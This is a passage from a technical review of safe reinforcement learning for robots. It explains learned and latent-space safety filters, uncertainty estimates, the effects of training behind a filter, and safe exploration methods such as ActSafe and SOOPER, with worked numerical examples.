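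An ordinary simulator also doesn't indicate when it is wrong. It computes one outcome for every action, whether or not anyone has compared that outcome with the real robot's behaviour. The predictions of Dyna-SAuR's networks, by contrast, tend to differ from one another where the networks lack data, and its filter learns to avoid such states. Randomly varying a simulator's parameters helps only if the true value lies within the range that the engineer chose. For example, a filter trained with friction coefficients between 0.3 and 1.2 has had no training on a wet glass with a coefficient of 0.1.

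Both teams tested only finished policies on hardware, so their real-world results don't measure safety during training. A filter trained in a simulator could in principle protect a robot that continues learning on hardware, much as Wendl and colleagues' simulator-trained policy protected their race car. FAITH offers some indirect support for this. Zhang and colleagues froze a finished filter and trained a new task policy with it in place, and in two simple simulated tasks the new policy was safe in at least 99.9% of runs. However, they counted violations only after training. The hand's filter is less suited to this use, because Chuang and colleagues trained a separate one for each object and each frozen policy.

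### Safety without a proof

The safety guarantee from a barrier function or a reachability calculation holds for every state that meets its assumptions, including untested states. A learned filter has no such guarantee, because training improves its average behaviour over the states it was trained on, and its output anywhere else is extrapolation. Zhang and colleagues prove that training behind a perfect filter does not reduce the achievable reward, but they state that this result is not a guarantee for the learned filter.

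FAITH's discount factor shows how a small approximation can undermine the meaning of "safe". To make learning stable, the critic's training target mixes in the current value of h:

(1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), Q(s′, a′) }.

Suppose that h is −1 for ten steps and then unavoidably rises to 0.1, so the robot enters the protected region. With γ = 0.99, the estimate at the start is −1 + 0.99¹⁰ × 1.1 = −0.005. Because this is negative, the state counts as safe even though a violation is certain. A safety margin or a value of γ closer to 1 makes such errors rarer.

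Predictive and learned filters both depend on a model. A predictive filter makes a new plan for the robot's exact state, but a learned filter relies on a network whose output may be wrong even where the model is perfect. Dyna-SAuR checks for such errors with 1,000 to 2,000 imagined test runs in each evaluation. Even if none of 2,000 runs failed, the failure rate in the model could still be 0.15% per run, and the result would apply only to policies like those tested. The task policy then trains behind the filter to increase its reward, so if the filter wrongly allows a dangerous, high-reward action, the policy is likely to find it. The next round can correct the mistake, but possibly only after the real robot has failed.

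The evidence for a learned filter is therefore mainly failure counts, which are still high for many uses. With motion capture and the filter, the hand dropped 4 objects in 3.3 hours, or a little more than one an hour. This is a quarter of the rate without the filter. It may be acceptable for harmless objects such as a rubber duck, but not for a knife that could injure someone if dropped.

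## Filters that work from camera images

FAITH's critic measures how far a robot's body extends into a protected region, which is easy to calculate from the robot's joint positions. Many household accidents are harder to describe mathematically. If a robot lifts an open bag of sweets by the closed end, the sweets fall out. Anyone can see the spill in a photograph, but it would be very hard to write a formula that detects it, or equations for how sweets slide around inside a soft bag.

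The robot also can't observe the full state, because the sweets are hidden until they fall out. This problem is separate from high dimension, because even if a computer could fill a grid over every possible state, the robot would not know which cell it was in.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a latent safety filter. The filter applies Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to the latent state, the compressed code that a world model computes from camera images, and learns to recognize failures from labelled examples.

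### Building the filter

Nakamura and colleagues first train the world model on recordings. For the bag, they recorded 1,300 runs with a robot arm and two cameras. In 1,000 runs the arm moved at random, in 150 it picked up the bag without spilling, and in 150 it spilled the sweets. Like Recovery RL's seed data, the recordings include staged failures. An existing image network turns each observation into a latent state of about 98,000 numbers. A second network learns to predict the next latent state from the robot's action and the last three latent states, which together contain information about speed.

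Next, a person marks the recorded images in which sweets have visibly spilled. A small network then learns to give each latent state z a score ℓ(z), which should be positive for safe images and negative for failures. Its training minimizes

(average over safe images of max{0, δ − ℓ(z)}) + (average over failure images of max{0, δ + ℓ(z)}).

The loss is zero once every safe image scores at least δ and every failure image scores at most −δ. If δ were zero, the network could score every image as 0 without penalty.

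This classifier detects a spill only after it has happened. To detect one that is still to come but already unavoidable, the program solves the safety recursion

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of the average V(z′) },

where z′ is the next latent state. This is the same discounted recursion as FAITH's with the sign reversed, so a negative V means that the robot can no longer avoid failure. The program learns V and a safety policy that tries to maximize it, using only imagined runs. Each run starts from a recorded image. In one of the simulated tasks the runs last at most 25 steps, so that the predictions don't drift too far from the recordings.

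When the task policy proposes an action, the filter predicts the next latent state. If V at that state is above a threshold, the robot executes the action. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over. In theory the threshold could be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues set it to 0.3 for the bag to allow for errors and delays.

If the world model's predictions are random, averaging them in the recursion can make a dangerous action look safe. Suppose the best available action leads to a state with V = 1 in 80% of cases and V = −1 in the other 20%. The average is 0.6, well above the threshold, although the robot has a 20% chance of reaching a state in which failure is certain. Nakamura and colleagues note that a designer could use the worst of several random predictions instead. The model for the bag makes only one prediction for each action, so there is nothing to average, but it also can't represent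 chance.

### Tests with a car, blocks and a bag of sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that drives at a constant speed and must steer around an obstacle. The car's true state has only three dimensions, so they could compute the correct classification of each state on a grid. The filter received images and the car's heading, and it classified 97.6% of states correctly, compared with 98.0% for a learned filter that received the true state. Its safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 recoverable starting states, compared with 246 for the other filter. The filter was therefore almost as accurate with images as with the true state, but the world model learned from 2,000 runs of random driving, and the simulator labelled every image correctly.

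In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one run, V became negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, and the run ended with both on the table at step 28.

The task policy knocked over a red block in 36% of 50 runs, even though its training had penalized this. The filter reduced this to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. With 50 runs each, the improvement could be due to chance. A safety critic trained in the same world model did worse. At a threshold of 0.1, it allowed failures in 28% of runs. At 0.05, it allowed them in 22%, but the robot failed to finish the task in 70% of runs.

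For the test with the real bag, Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a poor task policy. It imitated people who lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed, so none of its examples showed a spill. With the bag open, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four, only one sweet fell out. The filter did not hinder a good policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it. The same filter stopped a human operator from jerking the bag upward.

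The filter still worked when the bag had a different colour or a black cloth covered the table. It failed to prevent spills from the stiffer bags of two kinds of M&M's. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image network represented the new bags as similar to the old ones, but that the world model had no training data on how they move.

### Imagined escapes from danger

Missing data can make a latent safety filter too cautious or too permissive. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the car's world model only on recordings of driving straight and turning left, the filter rejected states from which only a right turn could avoid the obstacle.

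*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrates the more dangerous error. A simulated car had to avoid two regions, but the recordings never showed it entering one of them. When the world model simulated the car driving into that region, the next predicted image showed it in a safe place elsewhere. World models often make this error because they have learned to produce latent states like those in the recordings, even in new situations.

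Suppose a camera-guided vehicle's model was trained on recordings without collisions, and ℓ is the distance to the wall. The vehicle is 1.5 m from the wall and moving toward it at 2 m/s, so it will crash even under full braking. The model correctly predicts that the distance will shrink to 0.1 m. The recordings don't show what happens next, so the model then predicts that the vehicle will be 3 m from the wall, as it is in many of them. The smallest predicted distance is 0.1 m, which is positive, so the filter classifies the state as safe.

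The search for the best action makes this worse. If the model wrongly predicts that some unfamiliar action moves the vehicle straight to safety, that action gets a higher value than braking, and the safety policy learns to choose it, which is another case of model exploitation.

### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, counts a highly uncertain prediction as a failure, much as Dyna-SAuR counts leaving the certain set. To estimate the uncertainty, they train an ensemble of small networks alongside the world model, five for the robot arm, to predict the next latent state. The uncertainty is

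u = H(all the predictions combined) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is a type of entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If the networks agree, combining their predictions adds no spread and u is zero, however noisy the predictions are. For two networks that predict a single quantity with the same standard deviation σ but with means a distance Δ apart, the formula becomes

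u = ln 2 − ln(1 + exp(−Δ² / 4σ²)).

The disagreement measure u is 0 when Δ = 0 and 0.38 when Δ = 2σ, and it can't exceed 0.69. Like UPSi's ratio, it measures disagreement relative to the noise. It can also reach its maximum quickly when the latent state is large. The robot arm's latent state has 1,536 numbers, and if two networks differ by only 0.1σ in each, u is already 0.67, so it may hardly distinguish a slight disagreement from a severe one.

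The new safety score is

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where ε is the highest acceptable uncertainty and κ is a positive constant. The recursion stays the same. The safety policy therefore avoids known failures, unfamiliar situations, and states from which it would inevitably reach either. In the example of the wall, the imagined jump to 3 m should have a high u, so it would count as a failure instead of an escape.

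The filter should measure uncertainty about the step from one latent state to the next, because after a jump the predicted state itself looks familiar. Seo and colleagues tested this on a simulated car, using recordings that contained no failures. A filter that checked only whether the predicted latent state looked familiar accepted 44% of the unsafe states, compared with 5% for a filter that used the ensemble.

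### Choosing the uncertainty threshold

Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives a threshold from examples kept out of training. In their hardware experiment, the robot pulled a block out of a Jenga tower and placed it on top. For each of 30 recorded runs kept out of training, they found the level of uncertainty u that 90% of the run's steps stayed below, and they set ε to the 28th smallest of these levels. If a new run comes from the same distribution as the recordings, there is at least a 90% chance that at least 90% of its steps have an uncertainty no higher than ε.

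This guarantee limits false alarms in familiar situations, but it doesn't ensure that the filter will notice unfamiliar ones, which matters more for safety. The threshold also has a large effect. In the car test without recorded failures, raising ε by 0.3 made the filter accept 56% of unsafe states instead of 5%.

### How much the uncertainty estimate helps

The benefit is greatest when the recordings contain few dangerous situations. In another car test, Seo and colleagues used 1,000 careful runs and 50 random ones, and the original latent safety filter accepted 30% of unsafe states, compared with 5% for UNISafe. With 1,000 random runs, the two filters were equally accurate.

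In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without letting the top block fall off the bottom one. Each row of the table comes from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
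| UNISafe without a separate noise estimate | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate but replaced more than a third of the actions. When process noise was not separated from model uncertainty (last row), the robot failed about as rarely but ran out of time much more often.

With a different task policy, trained by imitation, the original filter raised the failure rate from 44% with no filter to 51%. A filter that relies on false predictions can replace a safe action with a dangerous one. UNISafe reduced the failure rate to 15%, although 28% of runs then ended without a result.

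Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the Jenga tower collapse. The tower still fell in 82% of the replays with the original filter, but in 8% with UNISafe. This is strong evidence that UNISafe prevents known kinds of collapse on this tower. The test doesn't show that the robot could still finish its task, because a replayed sequence can't adapt when the filter changes one of its actions.

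UNISafe's own safety policy can be unreliable, so the robot stops and asks for help if the networks also disagree about the result of that policy's action. In one demonstration, the robot kept working when a block had a new colour but stopped when the scene looked very different from the recordings.

Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even in a familiar situation. They assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that nothing unexpected disturbs it.

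### Details missing from the latent state

Even UNISafe's networks can all make the same wrong prediction if the encoder, the part of the world model that turns images into latent states, discards a relevant detail. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that a latent state can contain everything needed to predict the reward but lack information needed to choose a safe action.

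If a safe scene and a dangerous one have the same latent state, a filter that sees only that state must treat them alike. It either allows an action in both scenes, so the robot sometimes crashes, or blocks the action in both, even though it is safe in one. A better classifier doesn't solve this problem, because its input no longer contains the difference between the scenes.

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) propose a way to measure how many actions a latent state forces the filter to refuse. They group recorded actions, each labelled safe or hazardous, into cells with similar latent states and actions. Their measure, the overlap, is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazardous one.

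Suppose there are three cells. The first contains 50 safe actions and no hazards, the second 30 safe actions and 1 hazard, and the third 20 safe actions and 9 hazards. The overlap is (30 + 20)/100 = 50%. A filter that allows or blocks each cell as a whole must block the second and third to avoid every recorded hazard, so it blocks at least half of the safe actions. It blocks exactly half if it allows the first cell. Mootz and colleagues' proof applies the same argument to any number of cells.

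The example also shows the measure's weakness, since one hazard rules out 30 safe actions. The overlap depends on the size of the cells, so it is useful for comparing latent states divided in the same way but is hard to interpret on its own. A real filter can also make different decisions within a cell.

### Three places to put the safety labels

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three designs in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball toward a goal. The filter receives the ball's position and speed as numbers, but a block placed at random in the maze appears only in the camera images. If the filter rejects an action, the ball brakes. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or the braking that follows.

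In the first design, the world model learns without safety labels, and a classifier then learns to recognize hazards from the model's latent state. In the second, the world model also learns to predict the labels, which should help it retain the relevant details. The third design leaves the world model unchanged and adds a separate encoder, trained only on the safety labels, that reduces the images and the ball's motion to 20 numbers.

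They calibrated all three filters to accept about 2% of hazards by taking one hazard from each of 598 held-out runs and setting the threshold at the 11th lowest danger score.

| | World model alone | World model trained with labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Hazards caused by the block that the filter accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
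| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Runs ending in a collision | 4% | 1% | 7% |

Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of its goals and collided in 48% of runs. The separate encoder removed most of these collisions without reducing the number of goals reached. It had a slightly higher collision rate than the other two filters, mostly because of contact with walls, but those filters often stopped the ball before it made much progress.

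To test whether each latent state represented the block, Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter using the ordinary world model judged both scenes correctly in none of the pairs, compared with 10% for the version trained with labels and 86% for the separate encoder. The block was plainly visible in the images, but the ordinary world model had left it out of its latent state.

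The calibration did not reveal this because most hazards involved walls. The filter on the ordinary world model accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block and still met its 2% target for hazards overall.

A refusal rate also depends on the quality of the classifier. When the same kind of classifier received the full state, including the block's exact position, it still refused 26% of safe actions, more than the classifier that used the separate encoder. The results come from one maze, and Mootz and colleagues trained each of the two world models only once. The 2% guarantee applies to hazards like those in the recordings of random actions, not to those a planner runs into.

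### Constraints given as a picture

A separate encoder trained on one set of labels doesn't work when the owner changes the rules. A robot that sweeps a table may have to keep crumbs out of one corner today and collect them there tomorrow. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that accepts the constraint as an image of what must not happen. The filter's score depends on how similar the current latent state is to that image. During training, the program picks random recorded images as constraints, so one filter learns to avoid many outcomes.

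The latent state's similarity measure isn't good enough for this, because two images can look alike for reasons unrelated to safety. Agrawal and colleagues therefore train an extra network to measure similarity by the positions of the objects. In a simulated car test, the filter accepted 48% of unsafe states without this network and 8% with it. With the network, the filter kept the car safe for 92% of starting states, about as often as a filter trained for a single fixed constraint.

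AnySafe sets the threshold by conformal prediction, using pairs of images that people would regard as the same failure. A stricter setting makes the robot start keeping its distance earlier. AnySafe replayed 30 recorded sweeps toward forbidden regions on a real arm sweeping small objects. The objects came too close in less than 2% of the recorded states. AnySafe handles only constraints that resemble the images in its training data, and its extra network needs recordings with the objects' positions marked.

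### Guarding finished policies

None of these four studies used its filter while a policy was learning. Nakamura et al. and Seo et al. protected trained policies and human operators, and also replayed recorded actions. Agrawal et al. tested AnySafe with an operator and with replays, and Mootz et al. used a fixed planner. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield used a world model during training, but only in simulation, and there were thousands of violations.

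In both simulated block tasks, the task policy ran and made mistakes before the filter existed. Much of the data for the world models came from these runs, including many in which blocks fell.

Using such a filter from the start of training would be harder. A learning policy keeps reaching new situations, so the engineer would have to keep updating the world model, along with the classifier, safety policy and threshold that depend on it. The conformal guarantees would also weaken, because they assume that new runs resemble the old ones. UNISafe would block many of the unfamiliar actions that the policy needs to try. Seo and colleagues suggest that future work could use the uncertainty estimate to choose what to explore next. Some researchers avoid the problem by training the policy inside a learned video model, where its mistakes do no damage.

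## Learning and exploring under the restriction

A filter changes what a policy learns as well as what the robot does. Suppose the policy proposes to hold the vehicle's speed, the filter brakes instead, and the vehicle earns a high reward for stopping near the wall. If the program credits this reward to the proposed action, the policy learns that holding the speed is a good way to stop, which works only while the filter is there. The filter also limits the data, because an action that it always replaces never appears in the recordings.

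### Crediting a replaced action

*Safety Filtering While Training* describes two ways to record a step in which the filter replaces the policy's proposed action. Some algorithms can learn only from the current policy's own choices, so the program has to store the proposed action with the result of the executed one. Other algorithms can learn from any controller's data, so the program may store the executed action instead, as if an expert had demonstrated it.

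Storing the proposed action amounts to treating the filter as part of the environment. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a filtered Markov decision process, in which the action a leads to the next state and reward that the filter's output φ(s, a) would produce. A perfect filter, which intervenes only if the proposed action would take the robot out of the recoverable states, doesn't lower the reward that a safe policy can achieve. A conservative filter may rule out the best safe policy.

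### A filter in the environment or in the policy

An engineer can also treat the filter as the last layer of the policy, so that the learning algorithm accounts for how the filter changes each action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) compare the two arrangements for filters that pick the closest safe action. They prove that the best achievable reward is the same in both. For some algorithms with random policies, even the updates are identical, but the arrangements differ for deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given state.

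Both arrangements suffer from action aliasing, Markgraf and colleagues' term for the filter turning many unsafe proposals into the same safe action. Suppose that in some state the filter requires the vehicle to brake at 0.5 m/s² or more, braking at 0.7 m/s² would earn the most reward, and the policy currently proposes 0.1 m/s². Proposals of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 m/s² all result in braking at 0.5 m/s².

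If the filter is part of the environment, the program trains a critic to estimate the reward that follows each proposal, and it adjusts the policy to increase this estimate. The correct estimate is the same for every proposal below 0.5, so a small change to a proposal of 0.1 doesn't increase it, and the policy keeps proposing 0.1. If the filter is part of the policy, the critic evaluates only executed actions and can learn that 0.7 is better than 0.5. But the program must also calculate how the executed action changes with the proposal. Changing the proposal from 0.1 to 0.2 doesn't change the executed action, so the calculated improvement is again zero.

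With several motors, the policy loses only part of this information. Take the boundary from the half-space example, with its safe direction w = (0.8, 0.6). When the filter is active, a small change in the proposal changes the executed action by that amount multiplied by the matrix I − wwᵀ, which is

[ 0.36  −0.48 ]
[ −0.48  0.64 ].

Changing the robot's proposal by (0.08, 0.06), straight toward the boundary, has no effect, while changing it by (−0.06, 0.08), along the boundary, has its full effect. At a corner where two boundaries meet, small changes to a two-motor robot's proposal may have no effect in any direction. Robots with many joint limits probably reach such corners more often.

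An imperfect critic can help in the environment arrangement, because its estimate is rarely exactly flat. Random variation helps too. If the vehicle's proposals vary around 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, about 2% of them exceed 0.5, and the program can learn from those. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) relies on experience alone in this way. Its two simulated agents learn to compete against each other behind their own filters, with no reward penalty for replaced actions and no information about how the filters work.

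The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the square of the correction. With a weight of 1, the penalty is (0.5 − 0.1)² = 0.16 for a proposal of 0.1 but only 0.09 for a proposal of 0.2, so the policy has a reason to brake harder. Above 0.5 the penalty disappears, and the task reward leads the policy on to 0.7. However, the penalty also changes the goal, so a policy may take a long detour because the direct route often triggers the filter, even though the filter would have kept that route safe.

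When the filter is part of the policy, researchers add the size of the correction directly to the quantity that the policy is trained to minimize, because a penalty on the reward doesn't restore the missing information. Markgraf and colleagues propose training a second critic to predict future corrections from the proposed action, which works much like the reward penalty used when the filter is part of the environment. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy, but with suitable remedies this arrangement matched or outperformed the other in a range of tasks. It requires extra computation and a differentiable filter, whereas making the filter part of the environment works with any filter and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged.

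### Training with the filter switched on

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the effects of using a safety filter during training. They made a predictive safety filter part of the environment, penalized the agent for corrections, and started every training run from a state where the filter could find a safe plan. A simulated drone had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds. They trained each version five times and tested it from 100 starting points. The maximum score was 250.

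| Training method | Score with filter | Score without filter | Training steps outside the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 82.8% |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210 | 222 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 0.23% |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202 | 202 | 0.22% |

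The filter's largest effect by far was on violations during training. Unfiltered training had so many violations partly because the figure-eight extended beyond the permitted area and runs continued after a violation. With the filter, 0.22% of steps still fell outside the limits because the constraints were soft. At 50 steps a second, that is about one step every nine seconds.

The best filtered version reached a final score of 214 and the best unfiltered one 210, a difference much smaller than the variation between tests. But the version with all three changes passed a score of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than unfiltered training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) also reports faster learning, for a drifting vehicle. Early in training, the filter corrected the steering heavily, but the vehicle still strayed so far from its path that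 the run ended. Later, the policy needed few corrections.

A policy can become heavily dependent on the filter. With a correction weight of 1, the score fell from 214 to 31 when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues switched the filter off. With a weight of 10, the score stayed at 211, but the drone still broke its limits without the filter. An owner who plans to remove the filter after training therefore needs a large correction weight and a separate safety test.

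Each policy made five real flights with the filter on. The best policy trained with the filter scored 316 out of 375, compared with 264 for the one trained with neither the filter nor a penalty for violations. Training with the penalty but no filter gave a score of 312, so most of the gain didn't require training with the filter. While these policies trained in a more realistic simulator, the filter cut the share of steps outside the limits from 48% to as little as 3%.

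### Failing in the model instead

A program can also let the policy fail in imagined runs and penalize it for failing. The policy then learns to avoid danger, so the robot needs no filter when it acts. The penalty has to be large enough that the policy never gets more reward by failing than by staying safe. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2021) calculated how large that is in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*.

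The method assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that a robot in an unrecoverable state always enters the failure set within a horizon of H steps. For the vehicle, which can take up to two seconds to reach the wall under full braking from 2 m/s, H is 20 steps of 0.1 s. In the model, a robot that enters the failure set stays there and receives a reward of −C at every later step. Task rewards lie between r_min and r_max.

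A path that leads to failure can earn at most r_max for H steps, followed by −C forever. Its total discounted reward is therefore at most

[ r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ ] / (1 − γ).

A robot that stays safe forever earns at least r_min / (1 − γ). Every failing path is worse than every safe one if

r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ < r_min.

Moving C to one side gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

If rewards range from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.99, C must exceed 0.11 for H = 10, 0.22 for H = 20 and 1.73 for H = 100. A longer horizon needs a larger penalty because the robot can collect rewards for longer before it fails, and because a later penalty is discounted more. When H = 10 and C is at its minimum, the failing robot earns at most 9.6 before the failure and loses 9.6 afterwards, so its total is at most zero, which is what the worst safe path earns.

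The derivation fails when outcomes are random. Suppose that a risky action leads to a failing path worth 0 1% of the time, and otherwise to a path worth 100. Its average value is 99, so a policy will choose it over a perfectly safe action worth 50. With H = 10, C would have to be about 54 to reverse this choice, some 500 times the minimum for a deterministic world. A rarer failure or a larger reward for the risky action would require a larger C.

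Thomas and colleagues extend their result to a learned model that predicts a set of possible next states. An action is safe if this set always contains the true next state and the action's value is at least r_min/(1 − γ) even when the worst predicted state occurs at every step. In their experiments, using the worst prediction made the policy too cautious to explore, so they averaged over an ensemble's predictions instead, and the guarantee doesn't apply to the program they tested.

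They tested it on four simulated robots, including a humanoid, with imagined runs of ten steps. It earned at least as much reward as several methods without a dynamics model, including Recovery RL, with a fraction of their violations. A larger C reduced violations but slowed learning. Training began with data from a random policy, and nothing checked the robot's actions afterwards, so the method reduces falls during training but does not prevent the early ones.

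### A policy trained inside a video model

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same idea to vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. The policy controls a robot arm that must move objects without touching obstacles. A video model predicts what the cameras would see after each group of eight commands. One network assesses from the predicted images whether the task is succeeding, and another estimates the probability of contact at each step.

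The program imagines 16 runs from the same starting image and compares them. It measures how many standard deviations each run's reward and contact risk lie above the group's average, then gives the run the score

reward advantage − η × risk advantage.

Training makes runs with positive scores more likely. The weight on risk, η, affects which runs those are. A run whose reward is one standard deviation above average and whose risk is two above scores 0.6 when η = 0.2, so the policy learns to repeat it, but −0.2 when η = 0.6, so the policy learns to avoid it. The program raises η when the average risk exceeds a limit and lowers it otherwise. Training lasts only 20 to 100 updates, so the starting value still matters. On one task, the share of runs that succeeded without a collision was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6.

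Across 16 simulated tasks, the policy trained with SafeDojo succeeded without a collision in 53% of runs, compared with 39% for the policy before this training and 45% for the best competing method. Adding a barrier filter to the original policy lowered its share to 29%, mostly because the robot completed fewer tasks. When the obstacles were in positions the policy hadn't trained on, SafeDojo had almost no lead over the best competitor (49.6% against 49.5%).

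On a real arm, SafeDojo succeeded without a collision in an average of 70% of trials across five tasks. The researchers advise caution because they ran a modest number of trials. They used no recordings of real collisions, but each group of four simulated tasks required 1,500 recorded runs, half of them with collisions, so the approach depends on a simulator in which crashes do no damage. The contact labels also don't distinguish a light touch from a hard blow.

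### How a restricted robot stops learning

The policy can learn from imagined failures only what the model already predicts. To improve the model, the robot has to go where the model's predictions are poor, which many filters forbid. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, note that an accurate model requires data from potentially unsafe states, but avoiding every violation requires knowing all the dangers beforehand.

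The Gaussian process from the braking example shows how a robot can get stuck. It was fitted to a single recording of braking from 2 m/s. If a filter permits braking only from speeds at which the model's variance is at most 0.3, the vehicle may drive at up to 2.56 m/s. If it keeps braking from 2 m/s because that earns a good reward, even a thousand more recordings raise the limit only to 2.60 m/s. A single recording at 2.56 m/s would raise it to about 3.25 m/s. The permitted region grows quickly only if the robot works near its edge, and maximizing reward may not take it there.

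In *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, As, Krause and Sukhija (2024) divide safe exploration into three tasks: estimating which policies are safe, finding better policies among them, and enlarging the safe set. Their method, CERL, deals mainly with the first two. In simulated navigation from camera images, it kept the average cost within its limit throughout training, whereas two other methods took about 1.5 million steps to bring the cost within the limit. They note that enlarging the safe set generally needs some pure exploration, meaning trials the robot makes to gain information rather than reward.

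### A separate phase for exploration

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) presents its algorithm, ActSafe, as a successor to such methods. The first phase is pure exploration. The engineer supplies at least one policy known to be safe. In each run, the program picks, from the policies it classifies as safe, the one whose predicted path passes through the states and actions where model uncertainty is greatest. It then updates the model and the set of safe policies. After a fixed number of runs, it stops exploring and maximizes the reward within the enlarged set.

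A new policy joins the set if it is close enough to a policy already there. The known policy's expected cost under the worst plausible model, plus an allowance D for the difference between the two policies, must not exceed the limit d. If the two policies' actions differ by δ at each of T steps, and δ is small, the allowance is

D = T · ( L_c δ + T · C_max · L_f δ/σ ).

Here L_c and L_f limit how fast the cost and the dynamics can change, C_max is the highest cost of a single step, and σ is the standard deviation of the process noise. With 100 steps, σ = 0.1 and the other constants equal to 1, D is about 100,000δ. If the known policy leaves 5 units of the cost limit unused, a new policy's actions may differ from the known policy's by at most 0.00005. Less noise makes this allowed difference smaller, because the proof relies on noise to make the two policies' outcomes overlap.

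Under assumptions about smoothness and noise, As and colleagues prove that the robot stays within its expected-cost limit throughout and finds a nearly optimal policy after a finite number of runs. The calculation above suggests that a program following the definition literally would expand the set very slowly. For high-dimensional tasks, As and colleagues use a practical version with neural networks. They report significantly fewer violations than other methods in simulated tasks, some of which use camera images.

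Wendl and colleagues, several of whom also worked on ActSafe, object to a separate exploration phase because the robot spends time and computation learning a policy unrelated to its task, and its performance can be arbitrarily poor until the phase ends. The robot may also explore places the task never requires it to visit.

### SOOPER's rule for handing over control

SOOPER, the method that Wendl and colleagues tested on the race car, explores while it learns the task. Under its handover rule, the learning policy keeps control as long as

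cost so far + γᵗ × Q < d.

The cost so far is the discounted sum for the current run, t is the number of steps taken, and d is the budget. Q is the pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come if the backup policy takes over next. It is the model's prediction plus a penalty for the model's uncertainty along the way.

Suppose the budget is 5, γ is 0.99, and the car has used 2 units after 20 steps, so γᵗ is 0.82. The model predicts a further cost of 1.5 for a tight turn around a tyre, and the uncertainty penalty is 2.5. Q is then 4, and the sum is 2 + 0.82 × 4 = 5.3, which is over budget, so the backup policy takes over. After more runs near the tyre, the turn is just as dangerous, but the model's prediction is less uncertain and the penalty falls to 1. Q is now 2.5, the sum is 4.0, and the car may take the turn.

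The theorem requires a heavy penalty for uncertainty. Its weight is

C̄ · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n) · β/σ,

where C̄ is the larger of the maximum cost per step and a constant of the model, n is the number of state dimensions, β is the width of the model's confidence intervals in standard deviations, and σ is again the process noise. With C̄ = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 6, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, the weight is about 6,800. A model uncertainty of 0.001 at the next step would then add nearly 7 to the forecast, more than the whole budget in the example. The weight grows only slowly with the number of dimensions, but it grows in proportion to β, which may itself be larger for complex dynamics.

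### One objective for reward and information

SOOPER trains the policy in imagined runs and ends a run as soon as the rule would call the backup policy. The policy receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the backup policy would earn from that state. If that estimate is 40, the policy learns to avoid triggering the backup when it can earn 70 without it, but handing over control is better when it can earn only 30. This avoids action aliasing in the imagined runs because the policy's reward reflects the handover instead of crediting it for a corrected action.

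The program also adds a bonus for model uncertainty to the reward at every step. Suppose a familiar route earns 10 and an unfamiliar one is predicted to earn 8, with a total uncertainty of 0.5. If the bonus is 6 per unit of uncertainty, the unfamiliar route is worth 11 and the car tries it. If the new data reduce the uncertainty to 0.1 and the predicted reward is still 8, the route is worth 8.6 and the car returns to the familiar one. The same uncertainty also raises the cost forecast, so the robot seeks information where the forecast stays within the budget.

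The safety theorem of Wendl and colleagues limits the expected total cost of each training run, not the risk in each state. Its main assumptions are these:

- The process noise is normally distributed and independent from step to step.
- The dynamics, reward and cost are smooth, with known limits on how fast they change.
- The model's confidence intervals always contain the true dynamics.
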